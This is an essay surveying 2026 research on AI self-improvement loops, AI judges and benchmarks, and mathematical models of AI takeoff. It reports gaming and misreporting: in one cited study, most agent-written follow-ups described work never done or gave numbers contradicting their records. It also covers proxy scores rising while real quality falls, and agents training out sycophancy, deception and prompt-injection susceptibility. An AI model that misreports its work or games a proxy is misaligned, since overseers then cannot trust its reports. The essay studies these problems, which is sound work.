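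An anchor also doesn't make the agents' scores comparable over time. If one judge accepts 60% of a writer's papers and a stricter successor accepts 40% of a later writer's, the anchor shows which judge is more accurate but not which writer is better. Iacob and colleagues therefore chose a best writer for each epoch and had the same outside panel compare these writers.

### Rewarding a judge for rejecting its predecessor's choices

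To go beyond the anchor, Iacob and colleagues added an adversarial objective that rewards new judges for rejecting work the old judge accepted. They added it because the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

When a new reviewer takes over, the AI-written papers that the old one accepted go into a pool. Candidates for the next replacement then get the score

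Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers they accept, p₋ is the share of bad anchor papers they reject, and r is the share of the pool they reject. Here are three imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Good papers accepted | Bad papers rejected | Pool rejected | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 86% | 20% | 0.715 |
| Strict | 75% | 88% | 80% | 0.795 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.500 |

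The strict reviewer wins even though the lenient one is more accurate on the anchor. A reviewer can't win by rejecting everything, because half of the score depends on accepting good papers.

The search found a reviewer that accepted 32% of the held-out human papers and 29% to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers. Its accuracy on the human papers was 80%, lower than the more lenient reviewers' accuracy. In the proof experiments, agreement with human marks was 67.3% with a pool and 58.8% without one, though these margins of error also overlap.

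Equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the two groups of papers were equally good, and nobody checked that. The objective treats every paper in the pool as a mistake by the old reviewer. That is a reasonable guess for papers written from an abstract, but it becomes less reasonable as the writers improve.

The danger is visible in code, where tests can reveal which patches worked. One of the early DeepSWE reviewers judged 150 patches, of which 136 passed the tests. It approved 94% of the working patches and 93% of the faulty ones. If everything it approved went into the pool, about 91% of the pool was working code, and later reviewers earned points for rejecting that code. This may be one reason the final reviewer was harsh. Among patches that earlier reviewers had also judged, it approved 19% of the faulty ones, compared with their 85%, and 47% of the working ones, compared with their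 89%.

The adversarial objective can therefore correct a bias that people have already noticed and can describe. It assumes that certain work is bad without adding any new knowledge of which work is good. If an agent produced a proof that was better than anything in the anchor and the old judge accepted it, the next judge would be rewarded for rejecting it. In their July account, Iacob and colleagues called the adversarial reviewer a first small example of adding richer objectives to an anchor, and said that how far this could go was an open question.

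### When the score rises and the work gets worse

A judge that improves on its anchor at every replacement can still lead the agents in the wrong direction. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that guarantees about a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, do not control drift in the goal itself.

Their construction needs no cheating. Imagine a program that solves ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them. A test with a time limit gives it 0 out of 10, although its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another:

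| Updates accepted | Score with the time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The loop correctly accepts every update by its own standard, yet each update makes the program worse. The proof shows that a rising proxy score can't rule out this outcome, not that real loops usually behave this way. The same reasoning applies to any quality that an anchor leaves out. For example, a series of reviewers could agree more and more closely with past conference decisions while the writers they guide lose a strength that those decisions never measured.

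Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a larger budget, because a longer time limit would reveal the loss in their example. They note that their theorems cover only fully automatic checks and leave open what a loop could achieve by consulting people. For a paper reviewer, the equivalent of a longer time limit might be having experts read a sample of the papers it has recently accepted and adding their verdicts to the anchor. People would then be supplying new benchmarks again, this time for the judge.

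## Self-improvement without a supplied benchmark

Even the Red Queen Gödel Machine relied on papers and proofs that people had labelled. Other experiments from 2026 had agents improve themselves or do research with no benchmark to aim at. If agents did well without one, the supply of new benchmarks would matter less.

### An open goal, a named skill or a benchmark

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent up to 30 hours to improve itself. The agent consisted of a 27-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a minimal harness that could run commands and summarise a long history. In each of ten rounds, the agent could rewrite its harness, train its model or both. A separate controller accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it was better, and that version carried out the next round.

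The researchers varied how much they told the agent:

- **Open goal:** improve your capabilities without losing existing ones. The agent chose what to work on.
- **Named skill:** get better at reasoning, knowledge or work with tools. The agent still had no benchmark.
- **Benchmark guidance:** get better at AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), SimpleQA (short factual questions) or Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line). The agent could ask for its score.

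In every setting the instructions also told the agent to write its own tests.

This makes seven tasks. For each task, Qu and colleagues report one run in which the agent improved itself. They report 14 more runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra improved the agent instead. The table gives the scores from the self-improvement runs. The scores in the last row come from three separate runs, each aimed at one benchmark.

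| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Open | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Work with tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |
| The benchmark itself | – | 60.0% | 18.0% | 65.6% |

With the open goal, the agent got better at science and mathematics questions and worse at the other two tests. The controller accepted only one change in that run, a new harness, so the run shows improvement but not recursive improvement.

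Guidance gave better results than the open goal on AIME and Terminal-Bench but left the SimpleQA score 16 points below its starting value. This drop was possible even though the agent could see its score, because the controller accepted any version that worked. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its best agent by score, so it would have returned to an earlier version. RSI-Env therefore tests what an agent can do with information from a benchmark, without the selection step that most self-improvement loops rely on.

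Several of these differences are too small to trust. AIME has 30 problems, and the agent tried each three times, so guidance beat the open goal by 54 correct answers to 51. The runs aimed at knowledge and at tool use both did better on AIME than the run aimed at AIME. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 of 89 tasks with guidance and 8 with the open goal, but the starting agent had solved 11. The SimpleQA gap between guidance and the open goal is about four standard errors on 500 questions, too large to be explained by luck in answering. But a second improvement run with the same instructions could have gone differently, so without repeats nobody can tell whether guidance caused the drop.

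Feedback had the largest effect when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the harnesses. Under the open goal, Sol produced ten new harnesses in 1.3 hours, and the agent's AIME score fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. With AIME feedback, Sol raised the score to 70.0%. Without a score to check, even a strong model apparently didn't notice that it was making the agent worse overall.

In all 12 runs without benchmark feedback, at least one of the four scores fell, although the agent was instructed to avoid this. The run aimed at knowledge, which is also the study's best example of recursion, shows the problem most clearly. A new harness raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%, and the updated agent then wrote 48 training examples that raised it to 88.0%. Meanwhile, its score on GPQA Diamond fell by 12 points, and the agent had no test that would have revealed the drop.

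Some methods give the agent a substitute for the missing score. *Harness^2* (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to its harness as new tasks arrive, tests them under matched conditions and keeps those the comparison supports. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the agent writes a program to judge its own answers and improves the program as it goes. Its answers won 57% to 59% of comparisons with answers the same models generated directly. On tasks with known answers, the average score rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. These gains are modest, and people still used benchmarks to measure them.

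### How far the gains carry

When one of a self-improving agent's scores rises and another falls, it is unclear what the agent has learned. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such agents learn, using six computer games. It compared three methods: ACE, which keeps a book of written advice; AHE, which also edits tools and the harness; and Hyperagents. The agents received a score after every game, so they did have a target. The researchers then checked whether the improvement carried over to increasingly different tests.

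For each test, they calculated how much of the gap to a reference score the agent had closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

In the game Combat, Hyperagents raised its score from 0.597 to 1.433, matching the reference score. ACE rose from 0.533 to 0.592, closing 6.6% of the gap between its starting score and the reference.

| Test | Cases in which the score rose |
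|---|---|
| The same tasks again, later in training | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks in the same game | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| A different game that needs a different main skill (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

Improvement usually carried over within a game. Between games it carried over only about half the time, although some of the gains were large. All three methods did better at Sweepmine after training on Hero but worse at Hero after training on Sweepmine. Two of the six games had only five test tasks each, so individual results are uncertain.

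In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, training on varied tasks prepared Hyperagents for hard ones better than training on progressively harder tasks, at least in two games. The experiment compared four training schedules. On hard tasks in Combat, Hyperagents scored 1.314 after random tasks of medium difficulty, 1.080 after tasks of increasing difficulty and 0.507 after repeating a single task. These three schedules ranked in the same order on hard tasks in Hero, but increasing difficulty worked best there on medium tasks.

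The study also found little recursion. The agents ended up with 915 separate changes, but none altered the improver, the part of the system that makes improvements, although Hyperagents was free to change it. In a further test on Combat, the researchers applied the method to an existing harness and explicitly allowed changes to the improver. The version built on a DeepSeek model scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed.

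### Two unpublished research questions

An AI system that could do AI research by itself would have to improve at work that has no score. The CRUX project tested an agent on such work in what it calls shadow evaluations. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The agent tried to answer each question, and the original researchers, who had spent months on the same problem, reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

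One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate its personality into traits and control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, open web access and several AI reviewers to consult.

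The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the second 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

The engineering was good. The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the initial ideas resembled their own. The failures came later:

- **Poor judgement of evidence.** The agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The detector agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and concluded that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".
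- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents replied by adding caveats and making smaller claims.
- **No return to the start.** The detector agent had 110 hours left when it rejected its last approach, but it never tried a new one.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their model credits.
- **Forgotten instructions.** The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers were too long for the conference.

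The AI reviewers graded each draft, which gave the agents a kind of score. They also raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, so a better agent might have used their reviews to improve. But the serious objections were hard to pick out among the minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that they can't tell from only two bad papers whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything.

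To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Sol did better in that it found a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It made no new contribution either. This makes OpenClaw a less likely explanation, but the check covers only one paper and changed both the model and the harness.

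Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. The twelve collaborators they asked for predictions in advance gave a median 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", so the rejections were largely expected.

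A larger study found similar weaknesses. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, and scientists at American national laboratories set conditions that each follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 follow-ups met them all. The final papers in the shadow evaluations were at least honest, but 114 of the 135 follow-ups failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

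### The case against climbing

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who lead the group behind the shadow evaluations, draw a wider conclusion. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they accept that hill climbing on verifiable tasks (keeping whatever changes raise a score) can speed up narrow work, such as making models cheaper to run. But they write that "we don't think it will lead to broad RSI or explosive progress". (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

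They argue that much of research happens before there is a score to improve. Someone has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when an approach has failed. A higher benchmark score doesn't show that an agent can do these things, and the shadow evaluations suggest that agents with excellent engineering skills can't. Consistent with this, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that on tasks that do have scores, the agents' best solutions mostly combined known techniques, and new approaches that held up were rare.

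Kapoor and Narayanan don't know whether open-ended research is necessary for rapid AI progress, or how quickly better training could fix the agents' judgement. There are some signs that this judgement is improving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, though they mostly failed to choose better questions.

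AI companies may be able to break much of their research into shorter and better-defined tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The same agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, so even engineering still needs people.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

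The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that people can turn many open questions into measured ones, and that agents then make progress on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten alignment failures out of small models. Alignment failures are tendencies that a model's developers don't want, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed in the shadow evaluations.

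Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing a training method and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. All five could see one another's results.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is low if any one share is low. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 60%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 2% has a higher ordinary average, 61%, but a geometric mean of 25%. The agents therefore gained little from mastering one benchmark and ignoring another.

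For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost every case under Petri, an audit in which an AI system tries to make the model misbehave over several turns of conversation.

This transfer depended on having several benchmarks. When a team optimized for only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or tool result), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one related test and −11.9% on another, where the model got worse. Three teams that each optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark also made large gains on that benchmark and almost none on average elsewhere. A self-improvement loop that optimized for such benchmarks one at a time could overfit to each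 test's quirks, while one that optimized for several together would be more likely to fix the underlying fault.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they picked the best of about 150 scored attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Even so, starting from a human idea gave the agents no advantage. For the two failures with published novelty scores, AI judges rated the winning methods about as original as the human ideas, so the complaint that agents only recombine known techniques may apply to many people too.

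In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is close to a real case of AI systems improving their successors. But the same audit guided the search and measured the outcome, and it covered only the ten failures.

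Climbing the benchmarks also brought diminishing returns. For prompt injection, the audit score (lower is safer) fell from 7.8 with one of the worst methods to 2.5 with a middling one, but only to 2.1 with the winner. For deception, the winner did no better than a middling method. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure. They consider several explanations, including that nothing more could be learned from the benchmarks. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

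Opus 4.8 succeeded with benchmarks and failed without them, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the benchmarks may not explain the result. The alignment agents could test an idea in half an hour and had to beat an untrained model, while the research agents had to produce a single paper good enough for a top conference. A fairer comparison would give agents the same question with and without a benchmark. For the detector, researchers could collect datasets on which a model's accuracy had or hadn't dropped, and score each detector by how accurately it separated the two groups. If agents then found a good detector, the lack of a benchmark would explain the earlier failure, whereas poor judgement would explain it if they still gave up after 14 hours.

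All of Anthropic's results are consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because people had already identified the ten failures and built the tests. Chen and colleagues likewise write that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then narrowed the title to "well-characterized" failures. They write that the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against" when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. One remedy they propose is a program that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. This would automate writing the benchmark, but somebody would still have to notice the failure.

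## Evaluation design as a limit in models of AI takeoff

Anthropic's alignment agents relied on people to build their tests. If AI systems speed up the rest of research, building tests could take up most of the research time. This might limit a takeoff, a period in which AI-driven research makes AI progress much faster. Three recent mathematical models of self-improvement have no term for designing evaluations, although better evaluations would change some of the quantities in them.

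### One slow step in a fast cycle

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, gives a first estimate. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, and researchers spend 20 of them designing evaluations. AI then makes everything else ten times faster. The other 80 days shrink to 8, so the cycle takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI also doubles the speed of evaluation design, as Adamczewski guessed it had for his own benchmark work, the cycle takes 18 days and runs about 5.6 times faster. The general formula is

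speed-up = 1 / (d/u + (1 − d)/k)

where d is the share of time that goes into design, u is the speed-up of design and k is the speed-up of everything else.

The 20% share is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With k = 10 and no faster design, a share of 5% gives a speed-up of 6.9, and 50% gives 1.8. At 20%, the speed-up can never exceed 5 unless design gets faster too.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a separate team designs the next benchmark while everyone else uses the current one, the 20 days of design cause no delay until the other work is four times faster. Beyond that point, speeding up the other work doesn't shorten the cycle. The team also has to guess which tasks will be hard for a system that doesn't exist yet.

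### When computing can replace design

Amdahl's law also assumes that no amount of other work can make up for missing evaluation design. Economists relax this kind of assumption with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. A common one is

speed-up = (d × u^ρ + (1 − d) × k^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here u is the amount of design work done in a given time, relative to today, and k is the same measure for other work. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With ρ = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula is Amdahl's law. The table keeps d at 20%.

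| Elasticity | Other work × 10 | Other work × 10, design × 2 | Other work × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 251 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 650 |

The last two rows differ little at a tenfold speed-up, but the difference is bigger in the last column. Slow design caps the whole process, however fast the rest becomes, if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is 1 or above.

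Computing can clearly replace some expert judgement. BenchEvolver, for example, checked new tasks by training a model on them instead of relying on an expert. But once an agent has mastered everything a benchmark covers, running it more often provides no new information. The elasticity of substitution could therefore be fairly high while a benchmark is new and close to zero when it saturates.

Economists have tried to measure a related elasticity, between computing and researchers' labour. The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, computing and labour could replace each other, which would allow rapid progress without more computing. This was no longer true when they accounted for how large leading experiments had become. Neither version separates evaluation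 design from other research labour, so the study doesn't show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

### When improvements reproduce themselves

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. His answer is a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

- **Recursive gain (a)** measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research.
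- **Operational closure (χ)** is the fraction of that gain, from 0 to 1, that makes it through to the next system. It is lower when AI's outputs fail evaluation, can't run safely or never reach the next system.
- **Frontier hardness (σ)** measures how quickly further progress gets more difficult.

Small improvements grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Even if they fade, progress may still be fast for other reasons, such as more computing power.

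In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, σ starts at 2 and χ at 0.5, so R starts at 0.75. If better evaluations let more of AI's good ideas through and raised χ to 0.8, R would rise to 1.2. A faulty benchmark lowers χ. If tests wrongly rejected a quarter of the potential gain and nothing else went wrong, χ would be 0.75.

A missing benchmark could also lengthen the delay, τ, before an improvement speeds up later research. When research is very fast, a small lead grows at a rate of about ln(R)/τ. With R = 2 and Burtsev's delay of six months, the lead doubles every six months. If developers had to wait another six months for a usable benchmark, it would double once a year.

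A shared benchmark might help developers recognise and adopt one another's improvements. Burtsev shows that this kind of exchange can sustain improvement that would fade at either developer alone. If two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other, the reproduction number for the pair is 1.1.

Burtsev's model still has no term for evaluation design. He measures capability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks, so adding a harder benchmark would change how capability is measured without making the AI more capable. His main scenarios also fix the limit of the current research approach, and he expects scientific or technical advances, rather than new tests, to move it.

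His scenarios differ only in the recursive gain. In each, he counts years from 2026 and sets baseline progress so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without recursive feedback. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose these values to show different kinds of behaviour, not as forecasts. For all of them, Burtsev assumes that χ rises smoothly with capability, from 0.5 today to more than 0.99 at AGI. This means that evaluation and every other step between an AI's output and the next system become almost perfect by then.

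The result depends heavily on that assumption. On Burtsev's capability scale, AGI is at 0.5, ASI is at 0.8 and the limit of the research approach is at 1. With a recursive gain of 6, R stays above 1 until capability reaches about 0.67, well past AGI. If χ stayed at 0.5, R would fall below 1 at 0.33, before AGI. Burtsev notes that human review may become a bottleneck as AI produces more. OpenAI's release of 419 mathematics manuscripts without a computer-checked main result created this kind of backlog for human reviewers.

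### Fixed and rising ceilings

The second model is simpler. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) consider an agent that repeatedly revises its work. Its quality starts at V₀ and can't exceed a ceiling, B. If ηₜ is the gain in round t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.9 can gain at most 0.5 in total. If it gained 0.02 every round, it would reach the ceiling after 25 rounds. With a fixed ceiling, the gains must therefore shrink towards zero, because if they always stayed above some positive amount, quality would eventually pass the ceiling.

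A rising ceiling makes continued progress possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if the first gain is 0.1 and each later gain is half the one before, the gains never stop, but their total stays below 0.2.

Whether a harder benchmark would help depends on why the agent stopped improving. It would give the agent room to improve if the agent had already answered every question in the old one correctly. But if the agent's language model couldn't solve the remaining problems with any harness, the agent would only fail more of them, and someone would have to retrain the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore argue that lasting progress requires expanding both the changes an agent can make and the tests it faces.

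Their equation uses a single quality score throughout, so it can't describe a move from one benchmark to another. If an agent climbs from 30% to 90% on each of five successive benchmarks, it gains 300 percentage points in total, but the last 60 may represent much more or much less progress than the first 60. Adding up progress across benchmarks requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

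The evidence that real agents behave this way is weak. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave agents up to four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. With the stronger of two models, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But the agent stopped working on a problem once it had passed, so the later averages include more solved problems, and the problems still unsolved were harder. In real software projects, the amount of code changed also declined over a session, but the same was true of human programmers before AI tools existed.

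The study also shows how much work a reliable evaluation can take. The researchers needed a score after every round, which the official software didn't provide, so they wrote their own scoring software. In testing, it failed 23 of 50 solutions known to be correct. They had to repair it and choose a new set of problems before they could measure anything.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Neither model says how close AI research is to a takeoff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate this. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing, and they measure capability in points on the Epoch index. Their estimate follows one extra point through the loop:

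1. The extra point makes research more productive by some percentage.
2. Algorithms become more efficient by about the same percentage. Cunningham and colleagues assume this because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
3. More efficient algorithms raise capability. Doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

If the final gain is larger than the original point, the loop sustains its own acceleration. This requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

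The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is a productivity gain of 9% per point. At that rate, one extra point would lead to another 0.56 of a point, then 0.32, and the effect would die out. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they think the effect of each point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

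Cunningham and colleagues' model has no term for evaluation design either. The closest term is data, one of the inputs to capability. They mention that people are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments and that AI could help design them. They leave research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing, to future work. Their calculation also assumes a steady supply of new benchmarks, because the Epoch index can't measure gains on tests that every model has mastered.

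Evaluation matters more in their explanation of why an acceleration might be narrow or brief. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. Those skills could advance rapidly while skills that matter to the wider economy lag behind, especially where results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an AI system that depends on two algorithms and can improve only one of them:

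1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. Raising A₂ to 10 raises A to 0.91, and no further improvement in A₂ can take A past 1. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computation instead of days. They call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to improve the other algorithm too.

They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, for example in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures. If so, the resources needed for evaluation would help determine which part of research becomes the bottleneck, even though the equations don't include them.

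### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, includes a form of research judgement by accounting for how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to measure this skill. They define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but their benchmark gives the AI its problem and tests only design and interpretation.

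In each of TasteVal's eight AI research tasks, the model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports back. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one powerful chip or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts did the same job, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard. If a model reaches the expert's score in 20 hours when the expert needed 40, it has twice the expert's experimental taste.

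The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 on this measure, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the leading models' figure has doubled about every three months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, two of its forecasts changed:

| Forecast | Before | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better research taste alone produces runaway progress | 51% | 88% |
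| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this substitution naive, and it depends on the recent trend continuing and on what they measure. Models are reaching an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has improved more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months with no acceleration.

The new input does not include the work of creating targets. People spent an average of 30 hours designing each of the eight tasks, and made sure each had an automatic score, quick feedback and plenty of room above the experts' results. In the 100-day example, a model with 2.3 times an expert's taste might shorten the 80 days of other work to 35. The 20 days of evaluation design would remain, so the whole cycle would run 1.8 times faster.

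A model that chooses experiments well when each one produces a score may still struggle when there is no score, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

### Who chooses the targets now

The figures AI companies publish mostly describe how much work AI does, not who chooses its goals. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers increasingly supply the goal instead of the method. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent running coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July. Both companies could reach figures like these even if people chose every target.

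One of Anthropic's measurements comes closer to testing judgement by comparing its models' decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Making good decisions within a project doesn't show that a model could choose which project to pursue, though. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that Anthropic sees choosing which problems matter as the remaining bottleneck.

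Researchers expect this division of labour to last for a while. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 participants described a similar path to full automation, in which AI first speeds up programming, then does parts of the research by itself while people set the overall direction, and finally runs complete research cycles.

According to the survey, people are still needed because a loop's evaluator limits its progress. It ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by running code against tests, then AI judges, then a model's own confidence. The strongest examples of self-improvement use the first two, though the survey presents this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. In one experiment it describes, models criticised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount they changed fell by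 55%. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again.

Choosing a target requires both judging research proposals and coming up with the right questions, and only the first skill fits this ranking. A system can learn to judge proposals it is given, and people can test how well it does. SoundnessBench does this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and all twelve leading models tested were too optimistic. Coming up with the right question, or noticing that an old one no longer matters, happens before there is anything to grade, so a loop with a perfect evaluator could still spend years on a problem that people should have dropped.

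Early evidence suggests that AI can at least notice when a target has stopped working. An autonomous system called A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving the training of a 30-billion-parameter model and placed eighth among about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Partway through, it found that its scores on its own test were reaching new highs while its results on an outside test were not improving, and it began to treat high scores on its own test as a warning sign. But people had set the overall goal, and the system needed the outside test to discover that its own had failed.

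To test for the missing skill, the survey proposes giving an AI system deliberately outdated or badly stated goals and scoring whether it notices the problem rather than how well it pursues them. Nobody had built such a benchmark by July 2026. Its designers would first have to agree on which goals were no longer worth pursuing.
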